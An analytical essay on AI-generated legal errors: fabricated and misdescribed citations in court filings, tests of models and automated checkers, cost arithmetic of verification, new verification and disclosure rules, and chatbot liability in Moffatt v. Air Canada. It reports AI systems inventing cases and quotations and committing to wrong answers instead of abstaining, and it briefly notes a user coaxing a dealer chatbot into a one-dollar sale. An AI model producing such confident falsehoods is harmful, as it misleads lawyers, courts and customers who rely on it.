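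Later models may do better, but the study gives two other reasons to expect more work for checkers. Newer models put more citations in each document, and they cite more obscure cases. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had later been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but fewer lawyers will recognize it and fewer free databases will contain it.

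Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Demir took passages from American judgments that cite a case and summarize its holding in brackets, removed the summary, and asked each model to choose the right one from five candidates or answer "none". For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the right summary was absent from the candidates. Six text-generating models chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly small models running on low reasoning settings, so the leading models may abstain more reliably.

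None of these tests gives a current error rate for the Westlaw and Lexis products that many American lawyers use, but a court order cited by Demir suggests that errors still get through. The October 2026 order, from a federal court in New York, concerned filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Why a lookup misses the subtler errors

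A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" works like an address. A person or a simple program can check whether a database has a case there and, if it does, whether the name matches.

A false quotation takes one more step to catch, because the checker needs the text of the decision. Searching that text for the quoted words will usually show whether the quotation is accurate, though someone who only skims for the right passage can miss one changed word in a short quotation.

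The lookup tests only whether a case exists, not whether the brief describes it accurately. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, define legal warrant as the relation between a claim and an authority that licenses it. For a claim to have legal warrant, the authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the facts, be current and have the legal force that the writer gives it.

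In their example, someone loses a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks an AI whether they have 30 days to appeal. The AI answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appellate rules. That rule is real and sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. On day 40, this person might give up an appeal that was still possible. To catch the mistake, a checker has to read past the cited rule and notice who the defendant was.

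Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their paper does not measure how common such errors are. Damien Charlotin's public database of court matters involving AI confabulation gives some idea. By Demir's count, 933 of its 2,203 matters in October 2026 (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

### Using AI to check AI

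Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,300 legal excerpts, most of them from appellate briefs filed before 2022, and planted errors in many of them. They then had several models look for the errors, using tools to search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found the most errors, 84.4% overall.

| Error | Check that finds it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
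| The case does not exist, or its name and address do not match | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Open the cited page | 52.8% |
| The quotation is altered | Search the text of the decision | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | Read the decision | 83.2% |

Page numbers caused the most trouble because free databases often lack them. GPT-5 also did well on unsupported claims, but the researchers had created many of those errors by rewriting correct statements to change their meaning, and misdescriptions in real briefs may be subtler.

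The bigger drawback is false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the test set were false. In an ordinary brief that share should be far lower, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, and a lawyer who keeps seeing false alarms may start dismissing flags without checking them.

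Some false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test set included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup missed. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two-thirds. A case missing from one free database may still be real, so a failed search is a reason to keep looking. This matters most to people without lawyers, because commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal there could fairly describe the necessary check as "a simple search on CanLII".

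Comparing a model's answer with a second model's can also catch errors. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a decision model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted an answer only when both models chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the computing bill, so almost all of the extra expense would come from the time people spend on those reviews.

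Whether the pair is better than Gemini alone depends on how many unnecessary reviews one would accept to avoid one wrong citation. If the two are equally bad, Gemini alone does slightly better, with a combined total of 21.4 per 100 passages against 22.1 for the pair. If a wrong citation counts ten times as much, the pair does clearly better, with a weighted total of about 107 against 187. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the ratio in legal research and would leave the choice to the lawyer or firm, not the vendor. That seems right for the risks the firm bears itself, but some risks also fall on clients, opponents and courts.

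### What checking a brief is worth

Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each has a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30). If the lawyer's check catches 95% of false citations, each citation has a 0.05% chance of being false and being missed, and the chance that the filed brief contains at least one false citation falls to about 1.5%. The table also includes the highest and lowest rates that Liu and colleagues found for ChatGPT versions from mid-2024 onward.

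| Chance that each citation is false | At least one false among 30 | After a check that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 26% | 1.5% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 31% | 1.8% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 87% | 9.4% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one false citation doesn't make another more likely. In practice, they often come in groups because a lawyer has pasted in a whole list from a chatbot. A 1% rate means an average of 0.3 false citations per brief. If they always came in groups of six, as in *Mata*, only 5% of briefs would contain any. Those briefs would be much worse but also much easier to catch, since a lawyer who found one fake would have good reason to check the rest.

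The check's misses may not be independent either. A lawyer who misunderstands a legal doctrine may misread every case about it. The 95% figure is also generous for errors that take legal judgment to spot. When Magesh and colleagues had a second expert grade 48 AI answers, the two experts agreed 85.4% of the time, although both knew they were looking for errors.

This comparison assumes that four in ten of the false citations are real cases that do not support the claim, and that a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Looking up 30 citations at a minute each costs $150, catches the invented cases, and lowers the chance of a false citation from 26% to about 11%. Reading the relevant part of each case, at ten minutes each, costs another $1,500 and lowers the chance to 1.5%.

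If the court discovers half of the briefs that contain a false citation and the penalty is $2,500, the fine in *Fletcher*, the lookup saves the lawyer about $180 in expected fines and just pays for itself. The reading saves about $120, which is less than it costs. At the same discovery rate, the reading pays for itself when the expected penalty is above roughly $31,000. Some penalties now exceed that, such as an award of more than $55,000 in legal fees that UIC Law Library reports from Alabama in March 2026.

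These figures depend on invented inputs, but the problem they illustrate is real. Opponents and judges are probably less likely to notice a misdescribed case than a nonexistent one, so the lawyer's financial reason to check is weakest for the errors that are hardest for anyone else to catch. The lawyer also doesn't bear the whole loss. UIC Law Library describes an Oregon case in which the court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, and even an error the court catches early takes up other people's time. A duty to read the cases makes sense partly because fines alone may not persuade a lawyer to read them.

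A careful lawyer would have read the cases anyway, so not all of the $1,500 is a cost of using AI, but it still reduces what the software saves. Magesh and colleagues say lawyers must choose between checking every proposition by hand, which undercuts the promised efficiency, and neglecting their duties of competence and supervision.

### Whether people actually check

Even a check that would catch 95% of errors is useless if nobody does it. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for filing AI citations they had not verified. These cases don't show how many lawyers skip the check.

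An experiment summarized by LLRX gives indirect evidence. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned AI tools to 127 law students for a set of legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents, produced confabulations at about the same rate as students who used no AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced confabulations. Both tools made the students much more productive.

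So the choice of tool affected how many errors survived, and the students did not fully make up for the weaker source with more checking. The trial measured only the errors left in the finished work, so it cannot show whether students checked little or checked carefully and still missed things. Practicing lawyers might also behave differently, because they have more experience and could lose their licenses.

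More reliable tools could weaken scrutiny, because the more often checking turns up nothing, the harder it is to keep doing it properly. At a 1% error rate, a lawyer who spot-checks ten of 30 citations will find no errors about 90% of the time. The lawyer may then assume the other 20 are fine, although there is still an 18% chance that at least one of them is false.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a run of correct output makes a fabrication more dangerous because it builds the reader's trust just before the fabrication appears. Their evidence is a mathematical model of the software, and they did not test any readers.

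The model reduces a chatbot to a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight earlier text gets in predicting what comes next. It sorts text into four types: neutral facts, correct legal analysis, a difficult question and fabrication. Each type is represented by a short list of numbers, such as (0.8, 0) for correct analysis and (0.9, 0.5) for fabrication. At each step, the model takes a weighted average of the text so far and produces the type that best matches it. In a scenario based on *Mata*, it repeats facts for two steps and gives correct analysis for six. It then switches to fabrication, which scores 0.477 against 0.472 for correct analysis.

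That result follows largely from the numbers Restrepo and colleagues chose. Fabrication scores 0.72 when matched against correct analysis, while correct analysis scores only 0.64 against itself, so any long enough run of correct text must end in fabrication. They blame the difficult question for pulling the model off course, but in their arithmetic the question delays the switch to fabrication, which would come sooner if the question were removed from the final calculation. They call the model an intentional simplification. It does not establish that commercial chatbots fail this way or that anyone could predict when they will.

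Their legal conclusion does not depend on the physics, because it rests on lawyers' existing duties. They say that courts "do not need the tipping-point theory" to sanction someone who did not check. Their warning against spot checks also holds if errors are scattered at random, as the ten-citation example shows.

### Counting the people who were caught

Charlotin's database had 149 cases in early June 2025, 39 of them new that May, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) puts the total a year later at 1,545. By October 19, 2026, it was 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, according to Demir. UIC Law Library found a similar rise in US federal courts alone, with 367 cases in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, over twice the previous year's pace.

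These counts come from a database that, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) stresses, records people who were caught. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not cover all fake citations. Some of its growth may also come from finding older rulings. After *Mata*, Willison had hoped the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake.

Some judges have concluded that earlier, lighter sanctions did not work. In a 2025 Indiana decision quoted by Liu and colleagues, the court wrote that such sanctions "have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The rising totals are weak evidence for that, because they depend on how many people use AI and how often someone notices the errors, as well as on how careful the users are.

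The number of recorded cases can rise even while the share of AI-assisted briefs with a fake citation falls. Suppose the number of these briefs quadruples over some period and courts become twice as likely to spot a fake citation. If lawyers were as careless as before, recorded cases would rise eightfold. If recorded cases rose only fivefold, the share of briefs with a fake citation would have fallen by more than a third. Both assumed changes are plausible, since AI use has spread and judges, opponents and automated checkers now look for these errors.

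Liu and colleagues found that people without lawyers account for a growing share of the cases each year. Someone filing a first lawsuit has probably never heard of *Mata* and has no license to lose, so sanctions on lawyers would do little to deter that person. The total number of cases could therefore keep rising even if lawyers are becoming more careful.

The counts are better evidence of the burden on courts, because every recorded case took up a judge's time. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check a random sample of filings and compare error rates among AI users before and after sanctions became common. They would also need a baseline from before chatbots, since lawyers made citation errors then too. Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten typing mistakes in the older briefs.

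## Rules that require lawyers to verify or disclose AI use

Since *Mata*, courts, legislatures and professional bodies have written rules about lawyers' use of AI. Some require lawyers to check the software's output, others require them to tell the court that they used it, and California's new statute requires both. None makes an exception for errors that the developer could not have prevented. *SB 574* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites the tendency to confabulate as a reason AI systems are "unsuited to practice law unsupervised".

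| Rule | What it asks of lawyers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Check AI output as much as the tool and task require | Advice, published July 2024 |
| State Bar of California, rule amendments | Verify the authorities they cite | Proposed, open for comment until January 12, 2027 |
| California Senate Bill 574 | Verify output and citations, and disclose AI use to the court | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
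| Fifth Circuit, certification rule | Certify that they used no AI or that a person checked its text | Dropped |
| High Court of England and Wales, *Ayinde* | Check AI research against authoritative sources | Existing duty, restated June 2025 |
| Northern District of Texas, local rule | Disclose AI use on a brief's first page | In force |
| Federal Court of Canada, notice | Declare AI-generated content | Took effect December 2023, revised May 2024 |
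| Civil Justice Council, England and Wales | Declare AI use in witness statements and expert reports | Recommended October 2026 |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, practice note | Verify citations and keep AI out of witness evidence | Took effect February 2025 |

### How much checking is enough

The American Bar Association cannot discipline lawyers, but many states base their professional rules on its model rules. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the association told lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 not to rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks for cross-examination ideas can discard the bad ones, so those ideas need less checking than a statement of the law.

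The opinion also allows less checking when a lawyer's experience with a tool gives good reason to trust it. In one example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate.

Such a test offers limited assurance. A tool that gets 5% of its summaries wrong has about an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.95^50). If the lawyer then relied on it for 1,000 contracts, about 50 summaries would be wrong.

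An article in the National Law Review calls this part of the opinion "internally inconsistent", because the ABA also describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target". A lawyer's good experience with one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform. The study by Liu and colleagues supports this criticism, since a later version of ChatGPT produced false citations at a higher rate than an earlier one. Testing a sample still makes sense for document sets too large to read in full, provided the lawyer repeats the test after each update. It makes less sense for citations in a brief, which are few and easy to look up. The ABA is firmer about court filings and expects lawyers to review the output, including its citations, before they submit it.

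The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, has had trouble settling on a standard. In August 2025, the state's supreme court asked it to consider putting its existing AI guidance into the binding rules of conduct. The bar's ethics committee approved a first draft in March 2026. The draft adds language to six existing rules instead of creating a new one, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

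After public comments, the committee softened the general duty. Under the June version, set out in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers should "exercise professional judgment regarding all aspects" of their use of AI. The duty remains firm for legal authorities that a lawyer cites to a court, a client or anyone else. For court filings, lawyers would have to make sure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which covers both invented cases and real ones that a brief misdescribes.

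Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, supported the June version but asked the committee to replace "all aspects" with a standard based on materiality and to state that checking should be proportionate to risk. The request is sensible, because checking every aspect of the exchange would waste effort when a lawyer uses AI to reword an email that sets a meeting time. But a risk-based rule leaves the lawyer to estimate the risk, and the lawyers in *Mata* would have estimated it badly. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page shows that the amendments are open for comment again.

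### Personal verification in California

While the State Bar was consulting, the legislature passed Senate Bill 574, written by Senator Thomas Umberg, with no votes against it in either house's final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), contains two standards for checking.

The first rule applies to all legal work. A lawyer who uses generative AI must "take reasonable steps" to verify its output and to correct errors in anything the lawyer uses. This is close to a negligence standard, so a lawyer who misses an error after a reasonable check does not break the rule.

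The second bars court papers from containing any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) quotes Holland & Knight lawyers who point out that this covers every citation, whether it came from AI, a paralegal or an old brief. A lawyer who skipped the check cannot argue in defense that it was reasonable to trust an experienced assistant.

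The statute doesn't define "verified", and its drafting history makes the word harder to interpret. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an earlier version required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation. In July, the Assembly committee's staff reported that Umberg had agreed to require a certificate that the filing lawyer, or a lawyer they supervised, had read every cited case. The enacted text contains neither the certificate requirement nor the word "read".

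A lawyer could therefore argue that looking up each case is enough. Holland & Knight's lawyers read the general duty more strictly and suggest that reasonable verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. Their reading fits the statute's purpose better because a lookup does not catch subtler errors. The Ninth Circuit has already told lawyers in federal appeals that they must read what they cite.

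The citation rule is part of section 128.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, which gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a faulty paper before the court can impose sanctions under that section. Unlike the federal Rule 11, it allows this time even when the judge raises the problem. A lawyer who cites an invented case can therefore avoid these sanctions by correcting the filing in time, though courts have other powers and the State Bar can still discipline the lawyer. The section also bars fines against clients for citations that their lawyers failed to verify.

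The new wording offers little to people without lawyers because it mentions only citations that an attorney has not verified. They still have the older duty to make a reasonable inquiry before filing.

### Whether lawyers need a separate duty to verify

According to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*, Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology has called the statute largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Those rules already required lawyers to be competent, supervise their staff and avoid misleading courts.

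The Fifth Circuit accepted much the same objection. After *Mata*, a committee of three judges drafted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Elrod recounts in *Fletcher* that 13 judges, professors and practicing lawyers commented, and that many considered the rule unnecessary. The court dropped it and posted a reminder on its website that lawyers must check their filings.

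In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" and listed 11 cases from trial courts in the circuit in which lawyers had filed documents containing AI errors. This casts doubt on the court's earlier conclusion that existing rules were enough to deter such filings. But it does not show that a certificate would have worked, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases it cites can sign a certificate just as carelessly.

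A certificate would still have helped the court afterward. Heather Hersh admitted only under questioning that she had used AI, and she never explained how she had checked her facts. The dropped rule would have required her to make a statement about this when she filed. If she had certified that a person had checked the text, the court could have compared that statement with the fabricated quotations.

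In England, the High Court also relied on existing duties in *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment covering two cases. In one, a barrister for a homeless man suing the London borough of Haringey cited five nonexistent cases. The law centre instructing the barrister did not normally check citations from specialist barristers. When the council's lawyers raised the problem, the law centre's reply referred to "cosmetic errors". In the other case, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank and another company, a solicitor relied on legal research that the client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

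Dame Victoria Sharp, giving the court's judgment, held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The solicitor could not pass that duty to the client. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but decided against contempt proceedings, although it thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify them.

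Sharp wrote that existing guidance "on its own is insufficient" and called for practical measures from people who run law firms and barristers' chambers. In later cases, the court would ask whether they had met that responsibility. Under the State Bar of California's draft, managers should similarly make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI. Making managers responsible adds to what repeated warnings to individual lawyers can do, because a firm can require a citation check before anyone files, which gives a tired associate less chance to skip it.

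Holland & Hart's article replies to Stacy that a statute is more uniform and easier to enforce than a patchwork of court orders and ethics opinions. The enforcement argument is weak, since California judges fined Amir Mostafavi $10,000 without any AI statute. The uniformity argument is better, but it applies only within the state's own courts. The strongest reason for the California rule is that it removes a dispute over what counts as a reasonable inquiry. Mike Sethi's firm had told law graduates to check citations, and Sethi could at least argue that this was a sensible system, but it plainly falls short under the new wording.

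Requiring the lawyer to do the checking can also make legal help more expensive. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, and a paralegal could check them at $100 an hour instead of a lawyer at $300. If verification means a one-minute lookup for each citation, requiring the lawyer to do it adds $100 to the cost. If it means ten minutes' reading for each, it adds $1,000. How much the statute adds to a client's bill therefore depends heavily on what counts as verification, which the legislature did not define.

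The actual increase should be smaller, since careful lawyers already read the important cases and clients save money when AI speeds up drafting. Under Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for reviewing AI output but not for the hours the software saved them. But a small charity that has relied on specialist barristers would have to duplicate some of their work if the charity and the barristers were both expected to read every case. If the charity takes fewer clients as a result, some of the people it turns away will ask a chatbot and file whatever it gives them.

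Nobody has measured how large these effects are. In *SB 574 Advances*, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel expects the California statute to do little to stop lawyers from using AI, which suggests that the firm considers the added burden tolerable.

### Telling the court about AI

Restrepo and colleagues report that the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". By leaving out the disclosure, a party certifies that it did not use generative AI to prepare any part of the brief.

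The Federal Court of Canada asks for a declaration in the first paragraph of a document that contains AI-generated content. No declaration is necessary if AI only suggests changes and a person chooses which to accept and makes them by hand. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer had cited invented cases from a tool called Visto.ai without declaring its use. The court accepted AI as a valid tool but ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally, far less than the American fines.

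California's statute is much broader. It requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose this "to the court for all documents submitted to the court". Legislators added these words late. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported that lawyers would not necessarily have to disclose AI use. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in July required them only to consider disclosing it for material they gave to the public. The official summary at the top of the enacted bill still doesn't mention the duty to disclose AI use to the court.

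The statute does not specify where the disclosure should go, how much detail it needs, or a minimum amount of AI use. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) describes the duty as covering AI that lawyers use "to produce" court documents. That wording might leave out a chatbot that only helped a lawyer find a case, but the statute has no such limit. A cautious lawyer may disclose every use of AI, including a grammar checker built on a language model.

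Disclosure can help judges and opponents decide what to check first when they cannot check every citation in every brief. It also creates a record of what lawyers say about their AI use. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit never established whether the lawyers had used AI, because they refused to answer. A lawyer who falsely states on the first page of a brief that they did not use AI has made a separate misstatement, which a court may find easier to prove than bad faith about the law.

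How well disclosure indicates risk depends on how many lawyers use AI and which of them are honest about it. This table shows three situations for 1,000 briefs, assuming that 5% of briefs written with AI contain a false citation, compared with 0.5% of the others.

| Situation | Briefs that disclose AI use | With a false citation | Briefs that do not | With a false citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
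| 20% of lawyers use AI and all disclose it | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 4 (0.5%) |
| 90% use AI and all disclose it | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 0.5 (0.5%) |
| 20% use AI, but only the careful half disclose it | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 13 (1.4%) |

When few lawyers use AI, a judge who checks only the 200 disclosed briefs will find ten of the 14 with a false citation. Once nearly everyone uses AI, the judge has to check 900 briefs to find almost all of those with a false citation, so disclosure saves little work. In the last situation, careful users have a false citation in 1% of their briefs and careless users in 9%. The disclosed briefs are then slightly less likely than the rest to have one, so a judge who concentrates on them is checking the wrong briefs.

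The figures are invented, but the last situation is plausible. Lawyers who follow disclosure rules probably tend to follow the duty to check too. If judges treat their briefs with more suspicion, the rule penalizes honest lawyers and gives others a reason not to disclose. The Canadian notice is meant to prevent this with a promise that a declaration alone will not count against anyone. That may reassure lawyers about the judge, but a client or opponent can still hold the declaration against them.

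A disclosure also doesn't show whether anyone checked the document, since a lawyer can truthfully write "I used AI" after reading all 30 cases or none of them. A statement that a named lawyer has read every cited case would give the judge more information, and it would apply equally to citations invented by an unlicensed assistant. According to Holland & Hart's article, dozens of American courts have issued orders on disclosure and checking. Lawyers who practice in several courts therefore also have to keep track of different forms.

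Routine disclosure seems worthwhile mainly as a temporary measure, while AI use is still uncommon enough to distinguish one brief from another. Later, courts could require disclosure only from people with a history of false citations, as the Ninth Circuit did with Sethi's firm, or ask about AI use after finding an error.

### Why evidence from witnesses is different

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, took a similar view of lawyers' own documents but not of evidence. A working group under Sir Colin Birss, a senior High Court judge, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (Civil Justice Council, 2026). According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the report proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in documents setting out their case or their legal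 arguments, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

A Civil Justice Council working group wanted lawyers to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. In its consultation questions, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), it also asked whether people would prefer a specific declaration of AI use in lawyers' documents. The Council made its final recommendations in October 2026. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Council wants AI use declared in the preparation of both witness statements and expert reports. The Council has called for a new practice direction, according to the headline of Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, so courts would still have to adopt the proposals.

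This distinction makes sense because anyone can check a legal citation against the published judgment, but there is no published source for a witness's memory. If a witness tells a lawyer "I think the light was red" and AI changes this to "the light was red", the witness seems more confident, and the judge has no document that reveals the change. The witness may not notice it either. If lawyers disclose AI use, the other side at least knows to ask in cross-examination how the statement was written.

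The Supreme Court of New South Wales goes further in its practice note, which forbids using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements. These documents must state that it was not used for that purpose. Experts need the court's permission before using it to write their reports. The court permits AI in written legal arguments but requires the author to verify that the cited authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant.

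That author may not rely solely on another generative AI tool for the check. Three other chatbots failed to remove the fabrications from Mostafavi's brief, which supports the restriction. A lawyer could still use software to flag suspicious citations and then open the cases, which is probably the best use of current automated checkers.

### When judges make the same mistake

Judges have also issued orders containing AI errors. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported case outcomes. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that blocked a state law against diversity programs. The original order misquoted the law and named parties who were not in the case.

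Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each judge said the draft had become public before the usual review. Courts punish the same failures of supervision in law firms.

Lawyers can also introduce invented cases into a court's order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order because the trial court had relied on two fictitious decisions. The California court in the dispute over Joan Pablo Torres Campos's dog left the order in place. According to ABA Journal, it declined to overlook the lawyer's mistake because that would "effectively excuse" her breach of duty. The Georgia result is easier to defend because an order based on nonexistent law harms the client and weakens trust in the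 court, and a fine can punish the lawyer.

Judges do not certify their orders under Rule 11, and American law generally protects them from suits for damages over their rulings. The usual remedy is a correction or an appeal, so the losing party must find the error and often pay to have it fixed. Courts therefore have good reason to impose strict rules on themselves, but most of their guidance is cautious.

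California's courts adopted a rule for their own use of generative AI in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use* (2025) explains that the rule sets general principles instead of prescribing how courts may use the technology, because the task force behind it wanted to balance uniformity and flexibility. A companion standard, summarized in the Assembly committee's analysis, advises judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that other people prepared for them, which would cover an intern's draft. It advises judges only to consider telling the public that they used AI. Interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025 similarly recommends independent verification and leaves decisions about disclosure to the judges and courts concerned. New South Wales is stricter and tells its judges not to use generative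 AI to write their reasons or assess evidence.

From January, California lawyers will have to tell the judge if they use AI on a routine motion, but the state will not require judges to disclose using it on their rulings. An earlier version of SB 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped them research or draft a decision, had relied on generative AI. Legislators replaced this with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit the existing standard.

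If disclosing AI use helps readers decide where to look for errors, the people bound by a judge's ruling have at least as strong a claim to it as a judge reading a lawyer's brief. There are some reasons to treat judges differently. Their discussions with clerks are traditionally private, and every losing party might appeal if a ruling disclosed AI use. Parties also receive written reasons in many cases and can check the citations themselves. But a lawyer's error has to get past an opponent and a judge before it binds anyone, while a judge's error binds people directly. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is already testing an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

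SB 574 sets stricter rules for arbitrators, private decision-makers whom parties use instead of a court. It prohibits them from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, already offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 past decisions, and parties can choose it for a faster result. The statute does not specify how its ban applies when the parties have chosen software as the arbitrator.

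## Customers misled by AI: Air Canada, Deloitte and product liability

Airline passengers, unlike lawyers, have no professional duty to check what AI tells them. When a company's chatbot misleads a customer, the customer, the company or the software's developer must bear the loss. In the best-known disputes the company has paid, and nobody asked how often its software was right. Product liability law has dealt for decades with dangers that nobody can remove, and the argument that some error is unavoidable carries more weight in American law than in European law.

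### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for grieving relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no discount after travel.

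Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the software. Moffatt then brought a claim, without a lawyer, before a British Columbia tribunal for small disputes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in such a claim, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

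Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Press accounts often wrongly attribute his phrase about a separate entity to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline's own version of the argument was also weak, because employers are ordinarily liable for what their employees do carelessly at work.

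Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two C$10 addition errors, both in the airline's favor, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

### What Air Canada did not explain

Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but he did not identify a test or filter it should have used. Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he had no evidence of a missing precaution. Moffatt had no such evidence either, but won because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers could reasonably hold that failure against a large company, but the result is close to strict liability, since an unexplained wrong answer was enough to make the airline liable.

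*Moffatt* doesn't establish that companies must pay for every confabulation, because an airline that had taken more care might win. It might show, for example, that it had tested the chatbot on 10,000 questions about fares, corrected the three wrong answers it found, and made the chatbot quote its policy pages directly. A tribunal could decide that this was reasonable care, and a customer misled by a remaining error would then bear the loss.

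The Air Canada case may not involve a language model. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots chose from answers that employees had written. If Air Canada's did too, a person wrote the false sentence, and the proofs about language models do not apply. Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court.

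Under contract law, if the chatbot's answer counts as one of the terms on which the customer bought the ticket, the airline has to honor it however carefully it tested the software. But courts generally don't enforce an offer that the other side knows to be a mistake. In 2023, for example, a user got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Moffatt had no such reason to suspect a mistake, because it is ordinary for an airline to allow refund claims after travel.

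The Hamm judgment of May 2026 against the German cosmetic clinic is a later precedent, and a stronger one because it comes from an appeals court and did not depend on the clinic having been careless. But the court only ordered the clinic to stop making the false claims, and did not award compensation to any patient.

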